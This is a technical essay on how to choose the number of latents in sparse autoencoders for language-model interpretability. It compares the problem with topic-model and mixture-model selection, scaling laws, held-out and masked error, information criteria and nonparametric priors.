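A symmetric prior gives every topic the same mₜ, while an asymmetric prior lets the model learn each mₜ from the collection. An added topic can then have a small share without taking an equal part of every document.

Wallach and colleagues fitted 25, 50, 75 and 100 topics to patent abstracts, newspaper articles and newsgroup posts. An asymmetric prior on the topics in each document, combined with a symmetric prior on the words in each topic, consistently fitted better than two symmetric priors. Topic use also stayed much more consistent as the number of topics rose. The patent abstracts still contained very common words such as "the" and "of", which dominated many topics under the symmetric prior. Under the asymmetric prior, these words were mostly confined to a few frequent topics, and the others were readable. Optimising the prior's parameters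 during fitting gave these benefits with little extra computation.

### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

SAEs have the same ambiguity between empty and duplicate components, as the fourth latent in the base64 example shows, but Rousseau and Mengersen's solution does not carry over. Their theorem depends on a prior over the components' weights and on averaging over all the parameter values that fit the data. An SAE has no mixture weights, and training it produces a single set of parameters. In this respect it is closer to maximum likelihood, which is unstable in a mixture with too many components. Whether a surplus latent dies or becomes a duplicate is more likely to depend on initialisation, the optimiser and any auxiliary loss.

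The L1 penalty can't substitute for the prior, although it corresponds to a prior on activations. It charges all latents at the same rate, so the penalty is the same whether one latent carries an activation or two copies split it. No value of λ therefore plays the role of Rousseau and Mengersen's threshold.

"Surplus" also means something different for SAEs. The theorem assumes that the data come from k₀ components of the kind the analyst is fitting, and that n grows while k stays fixed. Under the L1 objective, extra latents first go towards splitting, and they become surplus only when the rays run out. If the rays never run out in practice, a wide SAE has few surplus latents, and the number of active latents doesn't estimate the number of concepts the way the number of occupied components can estimate k₀.

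SAEs already have part of what Wallach and colleagues added to LDA with asymmetric priors, because the L1 objective doesn't require latents to be active equally often. One latent can be thousands of times rarer than another. Common latents still split, because splitting in an SAE comes from the penalty for having two latents active together. A closer analogue to asymmetric priors would be a penalty that varied between latents, so that activating a general latent alongside a specific one added little to the total. In the base64 example, if the parent latent had no penalty, the total penalty per input would be 1 with separate latents and 1.41 with combined ones. Wallach and colleagues' results don't show that such a penalty would work in an SAE. They do show that instability at larger sizes can come from the regularisation as much as from the size itself, so the regularisation is worth checking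 before concluding that a dictionary is too wide.

### The case for starting large

In *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, Sulam, You and Zhu (2020) found a strong reason to widen the dictionary despite the problems described so far. They generated data from a known dictionary so they could check directly how well a learned one recovered it. A dictionary is over-realized if it has more entries than the true one.

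In their first experiment, the true dictionary had 70 directions in a space of 50 dimensions, and each data point combined three of them. Sulam and colleagues learned dictionaries of between 70 and 500 entries from 300 data points, and repeated the experiment 20 times. They measured recovery by the average squared distance from each true direction to the nearest learned one, ignoring sign:

$$d(D_0,\hat D)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\;\min_{j}\;\min_{c=\pm1}\big\|D^0_i-c\,\hat D_j\big\|_2^2$$

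Here p is the true number of entries, D⁰ᵢ is a true direction and D̂ⱼ is a learned one. Over a considerable range of sizes, larger dictionaries had lower error on new data and were closer to the true directions. A dictionary with exactly p entries did worse, although it could in principle have been perfect.

The distance measure favours large dictionaries, because adding entries to a dictionary without changing the existing ones can never increase the distance. Sulam and colleagues dealt with this by removing entries from the learned dictionary. In a dictionary of 100 entries, each entry was either very close to a true direction or clearly different from all of them, and the close ones were used much more often. Keeping the 70 most frequently used entries recovered the true directions better than learning only 70 from the start. This advantage held across a range of dimensions, sparsity levels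 and dictionary sizes, and more weakly for other learning algorithms.

With a fixed amount of data, very wide dictionaries eventually overfitted. Sulam and colleagues' bound on the distance contains a term of order √(dp′ log n / n), where d is now the dimension of the data, p′ is the number of learned entries and n is the number of data points. A wider dictionary therefore needs more data. Adding noise to the data also gradually reduced the benefit of a wider dictionary.

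It is not fully clear why a larger dictionary recovers the true directions better. One possibility is that it starts with more random guesses, some of which are near true directions. But training only the surviving entries from their original starting values made recovery worse, so the other entries must have been useful during training even though they were not needed afterwards.

This gives SAE researchers two reasons to avoid a narrow dictionary. Training can get stuck in a poor solution even when the dictionary is the right size, and a dictionary that is too small will also hedge. However, Sulam and colleagues' data lack the structure that causes splitting and absorption. They chose each set of three directions uniformly at random, so no direction was the parent of another.

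Pruning the least-used entries is also safer in these experiments than it would be for an SAE, because every true direction is equally common and a seldom-used entry is therefore probably spurious. Language has many concepts that are rare but real. Deleting an SAE's least active latents could remove the latents for these concepts while keeping a frequent latent that blends several concepts. The experiments support training a larger dictionary than a researcher expects to keep, but an SAE needs a better test than frequency for deciding which latents to discard.

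## Comparing sizes fairly and scoring them on held-out data

Researchers who train a larger dictionary than they expect to keep still have to decide how large to make it. They usually run a sweep, training SAEs of several sizes on the same activations and comparing the results. The comparison is fair only if the SAEs differ in size alone, so their training must have progressed equally far and the same number of latents must be active on each input. The comparison also needs a suitable score, but the most common one, reconstruction error, tends to improve with size even when the data contain no more structure to find.

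### Setting up the sweep

The sizes should grow by a constant factor, for example 4,096, 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents. Adding 4,000 latents can change a dictionary of 4,000 a lot but one of 250,000 hardly at all. In Gao and colleagues' fitted law, every doubling removes the same share of the reducible error at a given L0.

Training starts from random weights, so two SAEs of the same size are never quite the same. A gap in scores between two sizes means little if two runs at one size differ by as much, which can only be checked by repeating the training with different random seeds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used five seeds per setting on artificial data and three in some of their language-model experiments. The test vectors should come from documents outside the training set, because tokens from the same document tend to have related activations.

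Larger dictionaries also need longer training. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs until the reconstruction error stopped falling, and the number of tokens this took grew roughly as M^0.6 for GPT-2 small and M^0.65 for GPT-4, where M is the dictionary size. A dictionary 16 times larger therefore needs five to six times as many tokens. The largest learning rate at which training converged fell as 1/√M, so the larger dictionary would need a maximum learning rate one quarter as high. A sweep that uses the same number of tokens and the same learning rate for every size puts some sizes at a disadvantage, usually the largest.

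Even with these longer runs, each latent gets less training. If the number of tokens grows as M^0.65 and the number of active latents per token stays fixed, the average latent in the 16-times-larger dictionary is active on about 60 per cent fewer tokens over the whole run. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero.

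### Holding L0 fixed, and at what value

L0 can easily hide the effect of size. The law that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs gives the reconstruction error, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average vector, for M latents with k active:

$$E(M,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\log k-0.017\log M-0.042\log k\,\log M}+e^{-1.32-0.085\log k}$$

By this formula, an SAE with 32,768 latents and 128 active reconstructs about as well as one with 290,000 latents and 32 active. Someone who compared the two without checking L0 would conclude that a ninefold difference in size had no effect. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs avoid this problem, but with an L1 penalty the researcher must adjust the coefficient at each size until the L0 values match.

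Matching L0 isn't enough if the shared value is a bad one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data from five perpendicular concept directions, each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so that two were present on average. The first concept tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. Another SAE, started from this correct solution but trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from it, and four of its latents picked up some of the first concept's direction. When the first concept tended not to occur with the others, the four latents picked up a negative amount of its direction instead.

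This is also hedging, even though the dictionary had exactly the right number of latents. When too few latents can be active at once, a latent that includes part of a correlated concept reconstructs better on average than a pure one. In a larger simulation, with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an L0 of 5 made every latent mix concepts. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents stayed correct.

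At a low L0, an SAE that mixes concepts can have a lower reconstruction error than one with the true directions. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true directions and restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Choosing the dictionary size with the lowest error at a low L0 may therefore select the dictionary that mixes concepts most effectively.

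To find a better L0, they propose a diagnostic based on the decoder. It projects every vector in a batch onto every latent's direction, sorts all the projections from largest to smallest, and takes the value at a fixed rank some way down the list. Most concepts are absent from any one input, so if the latents are pure, this value should be close to zero. Mixed latents raise it because they project onto many inputs where they don't belong. On the artificial data, the value was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

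They also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The diagnostic rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and simple classifiers that used a few latents worked best near the same L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the one whose "starts with S" latent failed on "short". The evidence covers three layers of two small models. In one of them, the diagnostic's lowest value lay in a long flat stretch, so the bend in the curve was a better guide than the minimum.

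Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't vary the dictionary size in their language models, so their results don't show whether the best L0 stays the same as the dictionary grows. It could fall, because splitting replaces two active latents with one, or rise, because a larger dictionary also has latents for details that a smaller one leaves out. Training at a few L0 values for every size is therefore safer, followed by comparing the sizes both at a common L0 and at the best L0 for each. The diagnostic can help choose L0 within one size, but its values aren't directly comparable between sizes because the recommended rank depends on the number of latents.

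If L0 changes during training, it should start high and decrease. On the artificial data, SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and moved to 11 recovered the correct directions, but those that started at 2 never fully did.

### Counting the latents in use

A sweep also shows how many latents each SAE uses. Choosing the size at which new latents stop becoming active can fail, as a sweep in *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows.

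They trained SAEs on gradients from image generators instead of activations. Each gradient describes how to change the representation of a word in the prompt so that one generated picture becomes more like another. For the word "monster", they collected 50,000 gradients with 2,048 dimensions each and trained TopK SAEs of six sizes with k = 32. They counted a latent as active if it was among the top 32 for at least one gradient. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the increase in active latents for every 100 latents added since the previous size.

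| Dictionary size | Active latents | Share active | Gain per 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% | – |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54.4% | 36 |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% | 23 |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27.4% | 16 |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% | 12 |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% | 8 |

Skierś and colleagues conclude that most of the additional capacity goes unused, and they choose the smallest dictionary as the most efficient. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid waste. But the number of active latents keeps growing by a factor of 1.41 to 1.49 with each doubling of the dictionary, or roughly as the square root of its size. The table therefore doesn't identify a size at which the SAE has run out of things to represent. It also can't show whether the 7,731 additional active latents in the largest dictionary are useful, since it gives only their number.

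The largest dictionary has more latents than the data set has gradients, and all the gradients come from a single word, so the exact numbers probably don't carry over to language models. The training recipe also affects how many latents die. Gao and colleagues had up to 90 per cent dead latents when they took no precautions, but only 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million when they used a better initialisation and an auxiliary loss.

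Counts of active latents are still worth reporting. If an SAE with 65,536 latents uses only 9,228 of them, its results are those of a much smaller dictionary, and a plot against nominal size would be misleading. The definition of an active latent has to stay the same across the sweep, because a latent that never activates in 50,000 inputs may well activate in 10 million. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens.

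### Perplexity and document completion

Topic modellers have long compared values of K by their fit to held-out documents. An analyst fits each model to most of a collection and calculates how probable it makes the rest. The usual way to report this is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_d \log p(w_d)}{\sum_d N_d}\right)$$

Here w_d is the text of held-out document d and N_d is its length in words. Lower perplexity is better. Suppose a model gives the words of a four-word held-out document probabilities of 1/50, 1/200, 1/100 and 1/100, each word given the ones before it. The product is one in 100 million and the perplexity is 100, the same as for picking each word at random from a list of 100. A model that gave the first three words 1/50 each and the last 1/800 would also score 100, so models with equal perplexity can make quite different predictions.

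Perplexity can get worse when K is too large, because a model's probabilities have to add up to one over all possible documents. A model that has learned accidental patterns in the training documents assigns more probability to documents with those patterns, which leaves less for the documents in the test set.

*Finding scientific topics* (2004) is the best-known early example of choosing K by likelihood, and it didn't use held-out data. Griffiths and Steyvers fitted LDA with between 50 and 1,000 topics to abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and estimated the probability of the whole collection at each K, averaged over the ways of assigning its words to topics. This averaging already penalizes needless topics, so in principle the method needs no test set. The estimate peaked at 300 topics.

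The weak point was the estimator. Griffiths and Steyvers drew samples z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ˢ⁾ of the topic assignments and took the harmonic mean of the resulting likelihoods:

$$p(w\mid K)\approx\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{p(w\mid z^{(s)},K)}\right)^{-1}$$

An assignment that fits the words very badly adds an enormous term to this sum. Such assignments are so rare that a practical number of samples usually contains none, which makes the estimate too high. *Evaluation Methods for Topic Models* (Wallach, Murray and colleagues, 2009) compared several estimators and found the harmonic mean too inaccurate to compare models reliably. The peak at 300 may be roughly right, but this method can't establish that.

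Document completion is a simpler alternative that Wallach, Murray and colleagues also discuss. The analyst splits each held-out document in two, estimates its topic proportions from the first part, and scores the words in the second:

$$p\big(w^{(2)}\mid w^{(1)}\big)\approx\prod_{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\theta_k\,\beta_{k,w_n}$$

The product runs over the words of the second part, θ̂ is the estimate from the first part, and β contains the topics' word probabilities. Suppose the estimate from the first half of a news report is 80 per cent Arts and 20 per cent Budgets. If "opera" has a probability of 0.01 under Arts and zero under Budgets, its predicted probability is 0.008. If "million" has a probability of 0.0005 under Arts and 0.02 under Budgets, its predicted probability is 0.0044. The perplexity of these two words is about 169.

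The split is essential because, without it, the analyst would estimate topic proportions from the same words used for scoring. A model with many topics could then fit its proportions to each document's accidental word counts and appear to predict them.

### Why held-out likelihood picks too many topics

The standard way to choose K is to hold out some documents and pick the K with the highest held-out likelihood. Even when that likelihood is calculated correctly, this procedure tends to choose too many topics. Lancichinetti, Sirer and colleagues (2014) found this in *A high-reproducibility and high-accuracy method for automated topic classification* when they tested the procedure on artificial documents in several languages, artificial documents with a known mixture of topics, and 23,838 real abstracts from six scientific journals. For the six journals, it suggested 20 to 30 topics.

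The journal result is the least convincing, because a journal may cover several topics. When Lancichinetti and colleagues looked more closely at the *Astronomical Journal*, they found separate groups of words for galaxies, star clusters and planetary orbits. The artificial collections are better evidence, since we know how many topics they contain.

A larger K can improve held-out fit even when the true number of topics is smaller, partly because the fitting algorithm gets stuck in poor solutions. In one test, every document used a single language and no two of the ten languages shared a word. LDA found the correct ten topics in about 20 per cent of runs when the languages were equally common, and in about 2 per cent when two of them made up most of the collection. In the failed runs, it typically split a common language in two and merged a pair of rare ones. Extra topics let the algorithm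 separate the rare languages even if it splits a common one. Sulam and colleagues' over-realized dictionaries helped in a similar way.

The likelihood itself also favours splitting large topics before it separates small ones. Lancichinetti and colleagues worked this out for a collection with one large language that has two subtopics. Each subtopic has U words of its own and shares C words with the other. If the model is one topic short, it can either ignore the subtopics or split them and merge two other languages, each of which makes up a share p of the documents. Ignoring the subtopics has the higher likelihood only if

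$$2p > p_E\,\frac{U}{C+U}$$

where p_E is the large language's share. If that language covers half of the collection, and each subtopic has 50 words of its own and 900 in common with the other, the model will merge two entirely different languages once they make up less than 2.6 per cent of the documents together.

Perplexity was also a poor guide to which model was right. On the artificial collections, it barely separated fitting methods that differed clearly in how well they recovered the true topics. (Held-out likelihood can conflict with readers' judgements as well, as a later section describes.)

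### Reconstruction error, recovered loss and scaling laws

For an SAE, the nearest equivalent of held-out likelihood is the reconstruction error on new activation vectors, often reported as explained variance. A related test replaces the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Many papers report the result as a fraction of loss recovered:

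$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstructions, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activations. The fraction shows whether the SAE preserves what the model uses, which reconstruction error alone can't show. But replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much that almost any SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2 per cent, yet with its reconstructions GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. Researchers who compare sizes should report the loss itself, or the computing power needed to train a model with the same loss, along with the percentage.

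In Anthropic's 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found that training loss fell roughly as a power law in the amount of compute used. They used fitted trends to choose the number of latents and the length of training for SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. These trends help divide a fixed amount of compute between more latents and longer training, but they don't show which dictionary best represents the model's concepts.

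Gao and colleagues fitted similar trends but called this way of choosing a size "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. A lower loss is the goal when training a language model for its predictions, but people train SAEs for their latents, and a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach regardless of the latents' quality. Their fits also improved when they added a constant, the second term in the formula above, as a floor that the error approaches as M grows. They suggest that part of this floor could be unstructured noise in the activations. The floor doesn't identify a best size, because the error keeps falling towards it. They also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, so a size that works for one model may not suit another.

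### What a falling error can hide

A smooth fall in the error suggests that each increase in size captures more concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that this doesn't follow. They treat training as dividing M latents among the concepts in the data. If concept i is present on a fraction p_i of inputs and receives n_i latents, training minimises

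$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i=M$$

where L_i is the loss on that concept. This assumes that each latent serves one concept and that different concepts lie in perpendicular parts of the space, so it leaves out absorption and hedging.

If each concept is a single direction with a fixed strength, one latent is enough to represent it. The best dictionary of size M then covers the M most common concepts, and a larger one adds rarer ones. If p_i falls as i^−(1+α), the loss above its floor falls as M^−α. In this case, the loss falls because larger dictionaries capture new concepts.

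Other concepts may take a continuous range of values along a curve or surface, which Michaud and colleagues call a feature manifold. They trained small SAEs on points around a circle, and the loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. If the loss on every concept falls as n^−β and β is greater than α, the number of concepts covered grows in proportion to M. When β is smaller than α, the number grows only as M^((1+β)/(1+α)), and a shrinking fraction of the dictionary goes to new concepts.

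A single common manifold can take up most of a dictionary. In one simulation with α = 0.5, only the most common concept was a manifold, yet a dictionary of 100 million latents covered just 3 million concepts. This happens because latent number n on the manifold lowers the loss by about βn^−(1+β), while the first latent for concept i lowers it by i^−1.5, both relative to the frequency of the most common concept. With β = 0.1, for example, these gains are equal when the manifold has about 97 million latents and the dictionary has reached concept number 3.3 million. The total loss falls smoothly as the dictionary grows.

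Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real SAEs, and their evidence is mixed. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could vary in strength, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They consider this the more realistic case and probably the best argument that real SAEs avoid the problem.

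The value of α is also unclear. One indirect estimate, based on how language models improve with size, is 0.07 to 0.34, which is above 0.05. Another comes from how often latents activate in two Gemma Scope SAEs. The slopes on a logarithmic plot of frequency against rank were −0.74 and −0.57, which Michaud and colleagues translate into an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their own model is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, and the harmful case couldn't arise over that range. Splitting and absorption also change how often latents activate, so neither interpretation of the slopes is reliable.

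They also looked for the crowding directly, since many latents on one low-dimensional manifold should point in nearly the same direction. Few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs had a very close neighbour, and in the one SAE they examined further, the close neighbours were all dead latents. An SAE for an image model had many more close pairs, but these could be duplicates. Checking for close neighbours takes very little compute and is worth adding to any sweep, because the error curve doesn't show whether a larger dictionary has learned new concepts or finer divisions of old ones.

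### Why the curve need not turn upward

Held-out data are very good at exposing memorisation, because a dictionary that has memorised its training vectors will fail on new ones. But an SAE has little opportunity to memorise when it has enough training data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens. Each latent has two weights per dimension, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, so the training vectors contained more than 7,000 numbers for every weight. The largest SAE in *ELROND* had about 0.4 numbers per weight, so a test set is much more likely to expose overfitting in that SAE than in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's.

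Held-out data don't catch excessive flexibility, because the encoder sees the very vector on which the researcher scores it. It isn't predicting anything about a new vector, only describing it, and a larger dictionary offers more descriptions to choose from. A topic model pays for extra flexibility because its probabilities have to add up to one. The sparsity limit on an SAE restricts how many latents are active but puts no price on choosing them from a longer list. (Description length, which a later section covers, does charge for the choice.)

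A small example shows the consequence. Suppose the data are points spread evenly around a circle of radius one, with no clusters and no preferred directions. The dictionary has M directions, evenly spaced, and only one may be active. On a new point, the squared error is the squared distance to the nearest direction's line, which averages

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\sin(2\pi/M)}{4\pi/M}$$

The error is 18 per cent of the squared length for 4 latents, 5 per cent for 8, 1.3 per cent for 16 and 0.3 per cent for 32. It falls towards zero even though the latents don't match anything in the data, and overfitting can't be the cause because the points are all new. Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent is the same construction in more dimensions.

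The score for a new vector would be more informative if the SAE had to predict something it hadn't been given. Document completion tests topic models this way, and the same idea works for vectors.

### Hiding part of each vector

Suppose a researcher hides one coordinate of each point on the circle and predicts it from the other. The visible coordinate determines the size of the hidden one but not its sign, so the best guess is zero, with an average squared error of one half. No number of latents can improve on that, although the ordinary error fell from 18 per cent to 0.3 per cent on the same data.

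Statisticians worked out a method of this kind for choosing the rank of a matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of data by the product of two smaller tables. The rank, k, plays the part of K. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, hide a set of rows and a set of columns at the same time, which divides the data matrix into four blocks:

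$$X=\begin{pmatrix}A&B\\C&D\end{pmatrix}$$

They fit a factorisation of rank k to D alone and use it, together with B and C, to predict A:

$$\hat A=B\,\big(\hat D^{(k)}\big)^{+}C$$

The plus sign stands for the pseudo-inverse, which generalises division to matrices. If A = 6, B = 3, C = 4 and D = 2, the matrix has rank one and the prediction is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which equals A. Owen and Perry prove that the prediction is exact when X and D both have rank k. For noisy data, they add up the squared errors over many choices of hidden block and pick the k with the lowest total.

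An older method fitted one factorisation without the hidden row and another without the hidden column, then combined the two. Its errors typically kept falling as k rose, much like an SAE's. In Owen and Perry's version, a needless component makes the prediction worse. For a matrix of pure noise with m rows and n columns, of which r and s are hidden at a time, the expected error per entry is 1 at rank zero and about

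$$1+\frac{1}{\big(\sqrt{m-r}+\sqrt{n-s}\big)^2}$$

at rank one. For a matrix of 100 by 100, the penalty is 0.0028 if a tenth of the rows and columns are hidden, and 0.005 if half are. Larger hidden blocks guard better against too many components but make real ones easier to miss. Hiding half of each worked well in Owen and Perry's simulations.

Owen and Perry extend the method to nonnegative matrix factorisation, which is closer to an SAE because the activations can't be negative. They fit D as a product of two nonnegative matrices, then find nonnegative weights for the hidden rows from B and for the hidden columns from C, and multiply these to predict A. For an SAE, the rows are activation vectors and the columns are their coordinates, and a comparable test could run as follows:

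1. Train SAEs of several sizes on the training vectors, with all coordinates visible.
2. For each test vector, hide some of the coordinates and choose at most k latents, with nonnegative activations, that best fit the visible ones.
3. Multiply these activations by the hidden coordinates of the latents' decoder directions and measure the error of the prediction.
4. Repeat with other hidden coordinates, and compare the average error across sizes at the same k.

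The second step can't use the SAE's encoder, which expects the whole vector, so the test scores the dictionary and not the complete SAE.

Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding Data Helps*, use the same idea during training. They first prove that when the data contain noise, minimizing ordinary reconstruction error can fail to recover the true directions if the dictionary has more entries than it needs. This can happen even with unlimited data and a perfect search for the best k entries. Suppose the true dictionary has p directions in d dimensions, and each input combines at most k of them. A much larger dictionary can have an entry close to every combination of two true directions. It can then represent the signal with about half of its k active entries and use the rest to fit the noise. Its error is therefore lower than the true dictionary's, and making the signal stronger doesn't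 remove the problem. This result applies to a fixed limit on active entries, as in TopK, whereas Dorrell's account of splitting concerned the L1 penalty.

To fix this, they choose the active entries using only some of the coordinates and update the dictionary using its error on the others. If the noise in different coordinates is independent, fitting the noise in the visible coordinates doesn't help predict the hidden ones. They prove that, as the signal grows relative to the noise, the true dictionary's masked error comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

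In their main experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues used a true dictionary of 200 directions in 100 dimensions. Each of the 1,000 inputs combined five of these directions, with noise about as strong as the signal. They learned dictionaries of 200 to 1,000 entries, starting from extra data points, and compared ordinary training with masking, which hides a random tenth of the coordinates at each step. Ordinary training left every dictionary larger than 200 further from the true directions than it had started. Masking moved every size except 1,000 closer, and its advantage over ordinary training grew with dictionary size. When the noise was very weak, the two methods did equally well.

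The proof doesn't fully explain these experiments. It requires a dictionary with on the order of p²d entries, about four million here, but the largest one tested had only 1,000. With only 1,000 inputs, ordinary overfitting may also have contributed.

There are also reasons to be cautious about using a masked score to choose an SAE's size. Chidambaram and colleagues used artificial data to measure how well masking recovered a known dictionary. They did not test whether the masked error was lowest at the right size. With masking, recovery changed little as the dictionary grew, so the masked error might well level off instead of rising. That would still be more useful than a score that keeps falling as the dictionary grows, because the point where the error levels off would suggest a size beyond which new latents do not improve prediction.

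Noise in a language model's activations may not be independent between coordinates, in which case the visible part of the data would help predict the noise in the held-out part. Rare concepts are also difficult because, as Owen and Perry warn, their method can miss a component that affects only a few rows or columns. They suggest randomly rotating the matrix to spread such components out. An SAE researcher can rotate the coordinates, but rotating the rows would blend many inputs into each vector and destroy the sparsity the SAE relies on.

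Masking also doesn't address splitting. In the base64 example, each of the three combined latents contains the parent's direction and one child's. They predict hidden coordinates as well as four separate latents do, because the parent and child do occur together. With noisy data, the combined latents may predict them slightly better, since one activation is easier to estimate than two when some coordinates are hidden. A masked score can show that a dictionary has started to fit noise, but not whether it divides real structure into the concepts a researcher wants.

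## Letting a penalty or a prior choose the number

Held-out error keeps falling as an SAE widens because it doesn't penalize having more latents to choose from. Statisticians can add a penalty on parameters or a prior on the number of components. For SAEs, a penalty on parameters is far too weak to matter. Description length gives a larger penalty because it counts the bits needed to specify which latents are active on each input.

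### AIC and BIC

The best-known penalties are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a model with q free parameters and n data points x, they are

$$\mathrm{AIC}=\log p(x\mid\hat\theta)-q,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=\log p(x\mid\hat\theta)-\frac{q}{2}\log n$$

where θ̂ is the parameter setting with the highest likelihood. The analyst picks the model with the highest score. (Many textbooks multiply both by −2 and pick the lowest.) Adding a component to a mixture of one-dimensional normal distributions adds a mean, a variance and a weight. With 1,000 data points, the log-likelihood then has to rise by more than 3 to improve AIC and by more than 10.4 to improve BIC.

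The penalties differ because AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data, while BIC approximates the log of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) sets out the usual derivation of BIC. With enough data, only parameter values close to the best fit contribute to the average, and the log-likelihood around that point is shaped like an upside-down bowl. The bowl narrows as 1/√n in each of the q directions, so the average shrinks as n^(−q/2), and taking logarithms gives BIC's penalty.

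This argument fails for a mixture with too many components. A surplus component can be empty or duplicate another, so many parameter settings fit equally well. The likelihood is then flat in some directions around its maximum, so the Fisher information matrix, which describes its curvature, has no inverse. More of the prior probability lies near a good fit than the number of parameters implies, so BIC penalises the surplus component too heavily.

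Drton and Plummer show how much BIC over-penalizes a surplus component in a mixture of two normal distributions with known variance. This model has three parameters, so its BIC penalty is 1.5 log n. In their simulations, the marginal likelihood fell at almost exactly this rate when the data came from two components, but the correct penalty was only 0.75 log n when the data came from one. A one-component model has a penalty of 0.5 log n, so the surplus component should add 0.25 log n, but BIC adds log n, four times as much.

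The corrected penalty depends on the true number of components, which is what the analyst is trying to find. Drton and Plummer's singular BIC therefore averages over the possible true numbers, weighting each by its own approximate marginal likelihood and working upwards from the smallest model. Suppose a second component raises the maximum log-likelihood by 1.5 on 1,000 data points. Both criteria still choose one component, but BIC makes that model about 220 times as probable as the two-component model, while singular BIC makes it only about twice as probable. Ordinary BIC is also consistent in many of these problems, meaning that the probability of choosing the true number approaches one as the data grow.

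For an SAE, even BIC's full penalty is tiny. Suppose a researcher treats the reconstruction error as Gaussian noise with the same variance in every coordinate, and doubles a dictionary from 16,384 to 32,768 latents on vectors of 768 dimensions. This adds about 25 million weights, which raises BIC's penalty by about 260 million with a billion tokens. A 0.07 per cent fall in the squared error raises the log-likelihood by the same amount, so almost any doubling that researchers have tried would improve the BIC score.

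### Priors that leave the number open

Bayesian statisticians can avoid fixing K by using a prior with infinitely many components, since any finite data set uses only some of them. For mixtures, they usually choose the Dirichlet process, which assigns data points to clusters one at a time. Each new point joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a concentration parameter α.

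Giving every document its own Dirichlet process would also give every document its own topics. Teh, Jordan and colleagues (2006), in *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, link the documents through a shared parent:

$$G_0\sim \mathrm{DP}(\gamma,H),\qquad G_j\sim \mathrm{DP}(\alpha_0,G_0)$$

H is a prior over possible topics, and G₀ is an infinite list of topics with weights. Each document j has its own distribution G_j over the same topics, with different weights. The number of topics in use can grow with the collection, and the analyst chooses γ and α₀ instead of K.

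A dictionary needs a prior that lets several entries be active at once. The Indian buffet process, introduced by Griffiths and Ghahramani, does for such models what the Dirichlet process does for mixtures, as *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014) explains. *Bayesian nonparametric Principal Component Analysis* (2017) gives the rules in terms of customers choosing dishes. With vectors as customers and latents as dishes, they are:

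1. The first vector activates a number of latents drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α.
2. The nth vector activates each existing latent with probability m/n, where m is the number of earlier vectors that activated it.
3. The nth vector also activates some new latents, their number drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α/n.

In an equivalent description of this process, each latent has its own fixed probability of being active, and these probabilities come from a distribution called the beta process. Averaging over the unknown probabilities gives the buffet rules.

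A single parameter, α, therefore controls both L0 and dictionary size. The expected number of active latents per vector is α, and the expected total after n vectors is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which grows only with the logarithm of n. With an L0 of 64, the expected total after a billion vectors is about 1,360 latents, a small fraction of the usual size of an SAE with that L0. *Economic Complexity Unfolded* (2017) notes that this prior may be a poor assumption for data with many features, or with sparsity that varies from row to row. Extended versions of the process make L0 and dictionary size less dependent on each other, but they give the analyst more parameters to choose.

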